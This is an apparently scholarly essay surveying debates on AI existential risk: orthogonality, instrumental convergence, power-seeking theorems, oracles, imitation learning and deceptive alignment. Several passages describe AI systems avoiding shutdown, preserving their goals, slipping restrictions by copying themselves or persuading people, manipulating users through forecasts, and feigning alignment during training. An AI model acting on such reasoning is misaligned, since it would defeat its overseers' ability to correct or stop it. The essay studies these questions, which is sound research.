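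Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes how the thesis could be wrong. A mind might keep wanting paperclips only if some defect kept it from seeing how pointless they are, and the same defect might limit its intelligence. A superintelligence paid to make paperclips would then outperform one that wanted them for their own sake.

Stronger forms of the thesis concern likelihood. One says that the AI systems people actually build are likely to combine great intelligence with bad goals. Another says that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, so knowing how intelligent a system is doesn't help you predict its goals. Neither follows from the weak form. A programmer could easily write a chess program that tries to lose, but nearly all chess programs try to win because people want them to. Even independence wouldn't make bad goals likely without a further premise about where goals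 come from. Goertzel supplied one in his first point by imagining a mind drawn at random, but developers don't build AI systems that way.

The claim that some unaligned AGI could end the world requires only the weak form and some way for the system to become powerful enough. The default claim requires evidence that foreseeable training methods will probably produce harmful goals. The weak form supports that claim only by removing the objection that intelligence would guarantee good behaviour.

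The weak form makes the universal claim harder to defend. If a highly intelligent system can have nearly any goal, it could want to prove theorems on a single computer, or have a fondness for humans that its developers never intended. Defenders of the universal claim would have to show that all such goals lead to disaster anyway. They usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources.

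### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for danger uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the case to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true on a charitable reading. But the first is about general intelligence, the kind humans have, only more of it. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a goal already set. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

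Müller and Cannon think the argument still fails if "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises. If it means general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful. Humans can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them for ethical reasons, so a mind that greatly exceeds humans should be able to do this too. If it means instrumental intelligence, a system can be superhuman without being dangerous. AlphaGo is already superhuman at finding good moves, but it threatens nobody because it can't consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to "widen the frame" and think about its electricity supply, its opponents and the rest of the world. Müller and Cannon regard that ability as a mark of general intelligence.

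Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++", a superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go. In the standard story, it can work out that bribing its opponent would let it win, that it could rob a bank for the money, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently never thinks that some things matter more than winning at Go, that promises are worth keeping, or that killing everyone is bad. Müller and Cannon find this limit on its thinking arbitrary. They question why a system clever enough to see that bank robbery is relevant to a board game would fail to see that the value of the game is relevant too.

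Müller and Cannon suggest that a defender of the argument could say that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, that they can but wouldn't, that they would reflect but never revise anything, or that they would revise their goals but not act on the new ones. They think all four replies conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect, revise their goals and act accordingly. They still think powerful instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly, and they acknowledge that they may have missed a sound version of the argument.

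### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) considers each of these four possibilities. He rejects the first because a system that couldn't reflect on its goals wouldn't be a superintelligence. He also rejects the last, because in AI theory a system's goals are by definition whatever it acts to achieve. He agrees that a superintelligence would sometimes reflect on its final goals, though he thinks nobody knows how often.

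Even a system that can question its goals may not change them. A paperclip maximizer might consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but it would judge "better" by its current goal, the number of paperclips. Keeping that goal would nearly always lead to more paperclips, so it would nearly always keep it. Häggström calls this "goal integrity". On this account, the system can follow every step of the argument for preserving ecosystems and still have no reason to act on it.

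Häggström imagines one exception, in which a stronger AI captures the paperclip maximizer, reads its code and offers it a deal. If the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, the captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. The maximizer accepts because doing so yields more paperclips.

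*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes when an AGI would have reason to change its own goals. The AGI must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how others treat it, and the others must be able to see at least part of its goals. For example, an AGI that fears its programmers will switch it off might make itself value their welfare, because a promise alone wouldn't convince them. But if the programmers can't inspect its goals, pretending works just as well, and an AGI that is already by far the strongest agent has no need to bargain. People most need an AGI's goals to improve in these two cases, where it is least likely to change them for this reason.

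In the case of the Go player, Häggström thinks Müller and Cannon's word "accessible" is ambiguous. It could mean that a system can consider whether a thought is true, or that it can come to believe the thought. A superintelligence can consider anything a human can, including the idea that killing all humans has negative value. But greater intelligence also makes it harder to believe false things, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For an agent that values only victories at Go, "negative value" means fewer victories. If killing everyone leaves the number of victories unchanged, the system is correct to reject the idea that it has negative value.

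This makes value words depend on the goals of whoever uses them, which Müller and Cannon would dispute. Häggström responds by trying definitions of "bad" that don't depend on the Go player's goals, such as "breaks the Ten Commandments" or "increases suffering relative to pleasure". Under either definition, the system can agree that killing everyone is bad, but this gives it no motive to stop, because it cares about Go, not about the Commandments or suffering.

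### What if there are moral facts?

Häggström concedes that his reply could fail if morality is objective. For that to happen, there must be objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them, and knowing them must compel the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If all three conditions hold, the paperclip maximizer would probably abandon paperclips. He also admits that his defence is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

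He is sceptical that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Objective morality might not protect us either. If it required maximizing pleasure, a superintelligence might turn all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever feels pleasure most efficiently.

The third condition is probably the weakest. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41 percent favoured internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate. Even if internalism is true, it may not protect people from a superintelligence. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could write excellent papers and feel no pull to behave well, but they say that such a person isn't making genuine moral judgements. By the same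 reasoning, a superintelligence could call killing wrong and then kill everyone, and internalists would say that it wasn't making genuine moral judgements.

Häggström's reply defends the weak thesis, since a system can be able to criticize a goal without having a motive to give it up. The reply is less informative about real systems, because goal integrity protects a goal only if the system has a definite one. Häggström says it is debatable whether humans have final goals, and he thinks our aims shift partly because we lack clear insight into what those goals are. An AGI with a jumble of values instead of one clear goal might also change its aims, for better or worse.

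### Values as part of intelligence

Heylighen argues that intelligence can't work without a jumble of built-in preferences. Living things must keep themselves going, and they have evolved many preferences that stand in for natural selection. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. These preferences also direct the animal's attention to food and danger, so it ignores most other things.

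Without such filters, Heylighen says, an agent faces the frame problem, which means it has too many possibilities to examine. A chess game with about 30 options at each of 60 turns has 30^60 possible sequences, or roughly 4 × 10^88, and the real world doesn't limit options or turns in this way. A paperclip maximizer that tried to list every obstacle, from termites to meteorites, would never finish. Language models avoid the problem by learning from human text which continuations are plausible, and they absorb human values along with human knowledge. Heylighen therefore thinks orthogonality doesn't apply to them, and that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as raw material.

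The frame problem shows that an intelligent agent needs some way to decide what is relevant, but it doesn't show that the agent's standards of relevance must be kind. A bitter taste helps an animal survive, and the filters on a tiger's attention help it hunt. Chess programs have the single goal of winning, and they beat every human without examining 10^88 sequences of moves. Heylighen can answer that their shortcuts work only for chess. It is still an open question whether shortcuts that work across many domains require broadly human values.

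Heylighen's point about training is more promising, because it concerns the systems people actually build. If models learn human values together with human knowledge, bad goals become less likely, which weakens the default claim. But developers also train these models by reinforcement learning, and Heylighen warns that strong pressure to maximize one measure encourages a system to exploit loopholes. Dung observes that developers can train systems to pursue almost any reward, however silly, though he leaves open whether this holds for the wide abilities of a superintelligence. We need experiments to find out how far such training overrides the values learned from text.

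### Why alignment doesn't settle the outcome

The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that an AGI that always tries to do what its operators want would itself be a catastrophic danger. It would give them enormous power, which they could use for war or to set up a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. Having good operators would only delay the danger, since power might corrupt them and others would eventually replace them. The risk of building a badly misaligned AGI might largely pass once people learned how to avoid it, but the risk of abuse would last as long as obedient AGI existed.

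Friederich tentatively proposes an AGI deliberately unaligned with any particular operator. It would respect human rights, contribute to human welfare and resist anyone who tried to seize control of it. He compares it to a university, whose norms of academic freedom help it withstand powerful people, and to a constitutional court. It might have its own preferences, perhaps for certain kinds of art or market rules, and people would freely accept them in return for its help.

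Friederich acknowledges that some would call this system aligned with human values, so it is a counterexample to the universal claim only if "unaligned" means not aligned with its operators' intent. An AGI that resists capture by a would-be dictator may also resist people who want to correct a mistake in its values. Friederich accepts that rushing to build such a system would be very dangerous if catastrophic misalignment is the larger risk.

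Nielsen worries about the power that superintelligence confers, whether people or machines use it. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one, but a superintelligence might find one, and the knowledge that produces medicines also helps produce weapons. Safeguards on one model don't prevent others from building a model without them. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful for making pandemic agents.

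He also thinks alignment research can increase the danger. Training on human ratings made chatbots polite enough to sell, and their success drew money into the race to build stronger systems. He doesn't deny that a superintelligence might escape control, but he complains that people who find this implausible dismiss the dangers of AI altogether, while many who find it plausible work on control and neglect the spread of dangerous technology.

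Nielsen says the best reply to his argument is that societies have usually dealt with new dangers as they arose, by controlling materials, screening orders and policing the few people who want to cause mass death. Aligned AI could help. He expects this approach to do well at first but doubts that institutions can keep up later. His argument is also a problem for Friederich's plan, because an AGI that refuses to serve a dictator offers limited protection if the dictator can build another one that obeys.

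## Why very different goals might lead an AI to seek power

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that people could predict a good deal about how a superintelligence would behave, even if intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. On his account, sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to survive, improve themselves, protect their goals from change and acquire resources, unless their designers deliberately counteract these tendencies, which he called "drives".

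The drives come from having a goal at all, rather than from instincts that developers install. A system whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to stay switched on if it predicts that there would be fewer paperclips without it. It would also expect fewer paperclips if somebody changed its goal, and more if it had extra steel, energy and computers. The same reasoning applies to a system whose goal is to calculate digits of π or cure cancer.

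Bostrom's 2012 paper restated the idea as the thesis of instrumental convergence. In his version, certain means would raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list of these means closely resembles Omohundro's, and Carlsmith and others add power to it. Bostrom later reached the same conclusion as Bensinger, arguing that even a superintelligence that wanted only digits of π could have reason to remove people.

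### Three claims about power

The argument for catastrophe needs more than the usefulness of power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future.

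Bostrom treats the second claim as a consequence of the first. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says it doesn't follow. A billion dollars would help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he would rather keep the time it would take, and he would probably fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on how useful it would be to have, what you would have to give up to get it, the risks, and the alternatives.

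Some people reply that acquiring power would have only small downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the downsides small is making an assumption about the agent's desires, which we shouldn't do if we accept the orthogonality thesis. Gallow's answer seems only partly right. Whether a system minds spending a year on something depends on its desires, but a more capable system should be less likely to fail, whatever it wants.

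The step to the third claim is larger. Thorstad finds money useful and hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power won't necessarily obliterate all its rivals, since it may give some weight to the welfare of their people.

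A defender may be right that the AI has no such scruples, but that is a claim about its goals, and Bensinger's argument includes it as a separate premise. Instrumental convergence was supposed to let us predict an AI's behaviour without knowing its goals. It might do so for the first two claims, but the third depends on what else the AI cares about.

### A choice with four possible endings

A small example shows why power might be useful to agents with unknown goals. An agent must choose between shutting down and staying on. If it shuts down, it stays in that state forever. If it stays on, it can then move to one of three other end states, A, B or C, and remain there.

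We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw a reward for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The agent sees the rewards and goes to the end state with the highest one. Ties have zero probability, so each end state has a one in four chance of being the best. The agent therefore has a one in four chance of shutting down and a three in four chance of staying on.

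With *n* open end states instead of three, the best policy avoids shutdown with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 90 percent with nine open states and 99.9 percent with 999. The agent stays on because its favourite outcome probably requires it, not because it fears death or enjoys power.

The result also holds without random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of these, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18, which is again three out of four.

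The example does depend on several assumptions:

- The agent knows where each action leads and always chooses the best policy.
- Only the end state matters, so the agent doesn't care about the route, the effort or the delay.
- The rewards are independent and come from the same distribution, so nobody has made shutdown especially attractive or unattractive.
- Shutdown counts as one end state, while the futures in which the agent stays on count as three.

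Changing any of these can change the answer. For example, suppose the designers fix the reward for shutdown at 0.9 and the other three rewards are still random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent now stays on only if at least one of the three exceeds 0.9. The probability of that is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, down from 75 percent.

### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved general results of this kind for Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. At each step, the agent is in one of a finite number of states, receives the reward attached to that state, and takes an action that leads to another state or back to the same one. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. An optimal policy collects the most reward. The discount rate, γ (gamma), determines how much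 future reward counts compared with present reward.

They define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. E means the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

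In the example with four endings and rewards between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The state where the agent can still choose among A, B and C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

The main results concern situations in which one action leads to at least as many options as another, in the sense that the options after the first action include a relabelled copy of the options after the second. Under some further conditions, the first action then leads to at least as much power, and is at least as likely to be optimal, for most ways of shuffling any reward function among the states.

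The proof starts with any assignment of rewards that makes shutdown the best choice, and swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for A. Staying on is then the best choice. Each assignment that favours shutdown therefore has its own counterpart that favours staying on, so at least as many assignments favour staying on as favour shutdown.

Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities open. So for an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most of them are very different from the game's scoring.

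The swaps guarantee only that at least half of the shuffled reward functions favour staying on. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised this minimum to three-quarters in a toy environment where the agent can shut down or settle in one of three other states. They suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

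These theorems aren't true just by definition. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to three end states and a more direct route leads to only two of them. With rewards between 0 and 1, the first route gives more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but it is the best choice for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

Turner and colleagues also say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. They conjecture that optimal agents with long time horizons tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but their theorems don't establish this. They note that nobody yet formally understands when agents that seek power in their sense would disempower anyone else.

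### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that "power" in these theorems differs from the power that people fear AI will take. In the theorems, an agent gains power when it is in a better position to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save the whales, drink green tea or benefit humanity would also want this. We can't conclude that an agent would disempower people without knowing what its goals require. Avoiding shutdown matters mainly later in the argument, to explain why people couldn't switch off an AI that was already trying to take over.

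He also questions the counting. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but can never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions make it optimal to enter. In the example with four endings, replacing shutdown with ten Dreamland states would make the agent choose Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13.

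If that conclusion is right, designers have an easy solution, because they can offer every AI a Dreamland. If it is wrong, it is probably because a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them about equally. But then we can predict little about such an agent's behavior from the number of states, and the original argument that an AI would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

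This is a strong objection, because the proportion of goals that favour staying on depends on how the modeller divides up the future. A defender could say that futures with a running AI differ in ways that matter for many goals, such as how many paperclips or theorems they contain, while the sheep-counting futures don't. This is plausible, but it relies on a view about which goals an AI is likely to have, and the counting was meant to avoid the need for such a view.

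Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can't learn much about how an agent will behave, or how easily it could have turned out differently, by swapping its values on paper. He imagines someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a person who likes robbery and hates helping. Such people may exist, but an ordinary upbringing doesn't produce them half the time. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of ways to assign values that favour a crime, but it doesn't make the person much more likely to commit one.

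### Gallow's random desires

Gallow grants more to the argument than Thorstad does. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assumes we should treat her desires as a random sample from all possible desires. He then uses decision theory to work out which acts those desires would probably make rational. Sia can care about anything, including how she reaches an outcome, so she may prefer calculating π to stopping to repurpose the atoms in human bodies.

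If Sia makes a single choice with nothing to decide afterwards, random desires are equally likely to favour either of two options. This is consistent with the example in which the agent avoids shutdown three times out of four. That agent has four complete plans: shut down, stay on and go to A, stay on and go to B, or stay on and go to C. In any pair of these plans, each is equally likely to be the better one. Staying on does well because three of the four plans begin with it. If chance determined whether staying on led to A, B or C, the agent would have only two plans. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would be better half the time.

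Gallow does find three ways in which random desires make some choices more likely than others:

- Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, at least if her desire for each outcome comes from the same bell-shaped distribution. An act with a certain result is more likely than a gamble to be either her best option or her worst.
- She leans towards keeping her current desires. If she changes them, her future self may choose something that she now likes less.
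- She leans towards choices that leave her more choices later. Suppose Sia can take a prize each day or wait for the next one, and the game ends when she takes a prize. Only one plan takes the first prize, and many begin by waiting, so she will probably wait.

Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the second of these in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent's goals don't rationally require it to preserve them, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has. Their argument is about what counts as irrational, so it offers limited reassurance if a system can predict, as Häggström's paperclip maximizer does, that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips, and acts on that prediction.

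Wanting more choices can lead an AI to risk its survival. Gallow imagines Sia choosing between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so if her desires are random, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, other things being equal.

It is also unclear whether killing people would give Sia more choices or fewer. Humans might switch her off, but they also present her with decisions that she wouldn't face in an empty world. The outcome of a war with humanity is hard to predict, so her preference for leaving little to chance might count against starting one. Gallow also points out that one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. If you ask people to pick a number up to a billion, they are more likely to pick 500,000,000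 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that its true parts don't by themselves make catastrophe the default outcome. His result weakens the argument that assumes we know nothing about an AI's goals. It doesn't show that real systems are safe, because their desires won't be random samples, and Gallow thinks we need empirical work to find out what those desires will be.

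### From theorems to trained systems

Developers don't choose reward functions at random, so training is much more likely to produce some goals than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that trained policies are rarely optimal. But they add that designers may find it hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking, and that researchers are constantly working to bring trained policies closer to optimal.

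Turner and Tadepalli removed the requirement that the agent be optimal. Their theorems cover many kinds of decision-makers, as long as changing a decision-maker's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. But the theorems are still about how many settings lead to power-seeking, and training doesn't pick settings evenly either.

Another argument that AIs will seek power starts from *coherence arguments*, which are meant to show that any advanced agent will behave as if it were maximizing something. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to represent their goals as utility functions, which give each outcome a number. The usual reason is that other agents can exploit incoherent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent for each trade it prefers. If it starts with a cherry, a trader can offer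 it a banana, then an apple, then the cherry again. The agent ends up with the same fruit and three cents less, and the trader can repeat this forever. An agent whose preferences avoid such circles and meet a few further conditions will act as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

Any behaviour maximizes some utility function. If a robot twitches at random, its behaviour maximizes the function that assigns 1 to a history of the world with exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. Gallow proves that if an agent can have desires about its own acts as well as their effects, then for any act open to it, infinitely many possible desires would make that act its single best choice. A system that accepts shutdown can therefore be a coherent maximizer. To get from coherence to power-seeking, one has to add that the system's utility function concerns results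 in the outside world, such as the number of paperclips, and that more power would improve those results. Thorstad, citing the philosopher Adam Bales, adds that it may not be obvious that artificial agents will act as expected-utility maximizers.

People who defend the argument, including writers at MIRI, therefore point to the tasks that companies want AI to do. Suppose a company trains a system to develop new drugs, and each project takes a year. Equipment breaks, suppliers fail to deliver and early results turn out to be wrong. The company rates the system higher if it works around these problems than if it stops at the first one. Over many projects, training strengthens whatever habits lead to success, and these probably include keeping resources in reserve, anticipating interference and making sure the work continues. On this view, training does favour some goals and habits over others,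 but the ones it favours lead to power-seeking.

This is a better argument than counting reward functions, because it starts from what developers reward. It gives a good reason to expect capable systems to pursue some instrumental goals, which is the second of Thorstad's three claims. It is less convincing for the third. A drug project needs a laboratory and a budget, but not the whole planet, and developers can penalize a system for exceeding its budget or ignoring instructions. Defenders of the argument answer that such penalties may teach the system to avoid getting caught, and that habits learned on small projects may extend to much larger ones when the system has more power. How far these habits extend depends on the system's aims, so some designs would give it only limited aims or none of its own.

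Thorstad thinks that broad training makes dangerous errors of this kind less likely. He describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it also came to value the keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He doubts that a system with wide knowledge would make an equally crude mistake about human welfare. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

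The answer is good evidence that the model understands the moral problem, but weaker evidence about how a more powerful system would act after long training on difficult projects. Still, Thorstad is right that no known case of a goal going wrong in training is nearly as severe as the third claim requires.

### Whether a solvable model could test the argument

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, explain why it may be very hard to find a better theorem that would settle this. They start from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. They then examine what they call "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", the hypothesis that almost any goal people could write down for an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it far enough. They take no position on whether it is true, and the version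 they study leaves open how much optimization this would take and whether any real system could reach that point.

A typical argument for the hypothesis has four steps. First, people will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" are hard to define exactly. Second, a system with a slightly wrong goal has reason to disrupt its environment, since it can use almost anything as a resource. Third, enough disruption kills people, because they depend on that environment. Fourth, restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful agent. If people draw a chalk circle around a robot and tell it to stay inside, the robot might persuade someone to act for it, build a second robot, damage its own camera so that it can't see the line, or find a trick nobody has thought of.

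To test an argument, a model has to include the things the argument is about. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to a dispute over whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon is useless for settling it, however exact its equations are. They derive the following requirements for the argument about extinction:

- Human concepts such as "harm" can't be basic building blocks of the model. An environment with two buttons labelled "help" and "harm" would assume away the difficulty of specifying values.
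- The agent can change or dismantle almost anything in the environment.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The agent has at least one way round its restrictions. For example, the environment might contain other agents that respond flexibly, let the agent copy itself, enforce all restrictions by means that the agent can tamper with, or work in ways that the designers don't know about.

The model's designers must at least have tried to make it reasonably accurate. For a rigorous theoretical argument, the model must also be simple enough for an outstanding team of experts to find strategies and prove them near-optimal.

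The example with four endings is very easy to solve, but it meets none of the listed requirements. It has no humans, no resources and nothing to dismantle, and "shutdown" is a basic element of the model with an assigned number. The real world meets every requirement, but nobody can solve it. Each requirement seems to make a model more complex, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model that meets them all might be too complex for rigorous analysis.

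The most informative experiments may require building increasingly powerful AI, which would increase the danger if the hypothesis is true. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that current scientific methods cannot determine whether AI poses a risk of extinction.

They haven't proved that no manageable model exists, and their requirements apply to testing the whole argument together. They also suggest dividing the question into smaller problems and studying each with a simpler model. The theorems of Turner and colleagues fit this approach because they address whether agents with unknown goals would keep their options open. Researchers would need other models to study whether those agents would take resources from people and whether anybody could stop them.

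## Superintelligence without goals of its own

The arguments about power-seeking concern systems that pursue goals, so they might not apply to a superintelligence that pursued none, if developers could build one. Researchers have proposed several designs: an oracle that only answers questions, an imitator that does whatever a person would do, a "Scientist AI" that only estimates probabilities, and a large collection of specialized services.

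A system without goals can't have the wrong ones, so "unaligned" needs a different meaning for each design. Usually it means that the system turned out to have goals, or that it does something other than the job its developers intended.

### Oracles

In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. A doctor might ask it which of ten molecules will shrink a tumour, read the answer and decide what to do. In a 2012 paper on ways of controlling such a system, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

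The word "oracle" describes how people use a system, regardless of how it was trained. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed. Such a system might have goals and, even when contained, pursue them by influencing people through its answers. Training on human ratings makes this more likely, because raters reward an answer for its effect on them.

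An oracle can be a superintelligence without being AGI under OpenAI's charter. It is unaligned if it tells users what pleases them instead of what is true, or if it chooses answers for the effects they will have.

Even an oracle designed only to make accurate forecasts could cause harm. Suppose depositors read its forecast of whether their bank will fail this month. If it announces a 5 percent chance, they stay calm and the chance really is 5 percent. If it announces 98 percent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 98 percent. Both forecasts are correct, but the alarming one has a smaller expected squared error. For a correct forecast *p*, that error is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for the calm forecast and 0.0196 for the alarming one. An oracle that chose its forecasts to minimize this error would announce 98 percent and very likely cause the bank to fail, even though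 it had no goal concerning the bank.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for election forecasts. One remedy it proposes is to ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or doesn't affect anything. This removes the reason to manipulate people, but the prediction no longer tells the depositors what they want to know, which is what will happen to the bank once they have read the forecast.

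An oracle can also cause a catastrophe by answering questions truthfully. If Nielsen's "recipe for ruin" exists, the oracle might give it to anyone who asks.

### The argument from imitation

To build an imitation learner, developers collect records of what people did in many situations. They train a network to give a high probability to each recorded action, then let it act as it predicts a person would. Language models learn in much the same way during their first and longest stage of training, by predicting the next word of text that people wrote.

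A good imitator of a well-educated adult would have roughly the abilities that Hendrycks's definition of AGI requires, and an imitator of scientists would be a STEM-level AGI in Bensinger's sense. Superintelligence is harder to reach by imitation. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), even a perfect imitator can outperform its source only in speed and consistency. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a way to go somewhat further, which is to have a model predict people who would exist under some condition, such as the scientists of a later decade. Its answers could then surpass anything people have produced so far, but would still be limited to what a conceivable human could produce.

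Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, give a short argument that imitators would be very unlikely to cause extinction:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who had such control would accept human extinction.
3. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.
4. An imitator that took total control and then caused or allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one.

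They conclude that anyone who expects the opposite owes a very careful explanation of how training towards a safe target would go so wrong.

In a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that nobody has controlled all of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history is weak evidence of what people, or their imitators, would do if they could. Another replied that people with enough money rarely take big risks for more. In their view, someone with $10 million wouldn't gamble it to get $10 trillion, and an accurate imitator wouldn't either. The first commenter agreed about the gambling, but expected at least a tenth of people to take the $10 trillion without others' consent if they could.

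The first commenter seems right about the history. The argument works for an imitator with ordinary human abilities, because it would inherit our limits as well as our motives. If the imitator has abilities that no person ever had, the first premise is no reassurance, and the outcome depends on how people would behave with that much power. The second premise is still plausible, but an imitator could seize power and leave people alive.

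### Could an agent grow inside an imitator?

A more worrying possibility is that the network imitates humans through an inner process with its own goals. Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that this could happen.

One objection, from Yudkowsky, is that good prediction requires deciding what to think about. The part of the network that makes these decisions pursues accuracy, and it might realize that it could predict better if it controlled the world's computers. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part must have some model of what its choices do. In all its experience, its choices have affected only the calculation it belongs to. A model in which they affect nothing else explains that experience perfectly, and is simpler than one that also describes how a calculation might influence events on Earth. This part of the network may know a lot about Earth, since it helps predict people who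 live there, but it has no reason to think it can act there.

Another argument concerns deceptive alignment, in which an inner agent imitates people faithfully during training to avoid being changed, then pursues its own goals once people use the system. Cohen and Hutter doubt that the inner agent would learn from an imitator's training that a later world exists in which its outputs matter. They also argue that it couldn't protect itself from being changed. Some other part of the network would have to work out what a human would do, and the inner agent's only useful job would be to pass on the result. Because that takes no intelligence, they say, training should convert the inner agent's part of the network to better uses. They admit that this isn't conclusive.

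Experiments at LawZero, the nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, weaken the first of these replies. Damiano Fornasiere and his colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The models could easily identify the affected sentence. With examples to learn from, they could also distinguish random noise from "dropout", a disturbance that developers use during training. A network may therefore have some evidence about whether it is in training, although the experiments don't show that any network uses such evidence to deceive.

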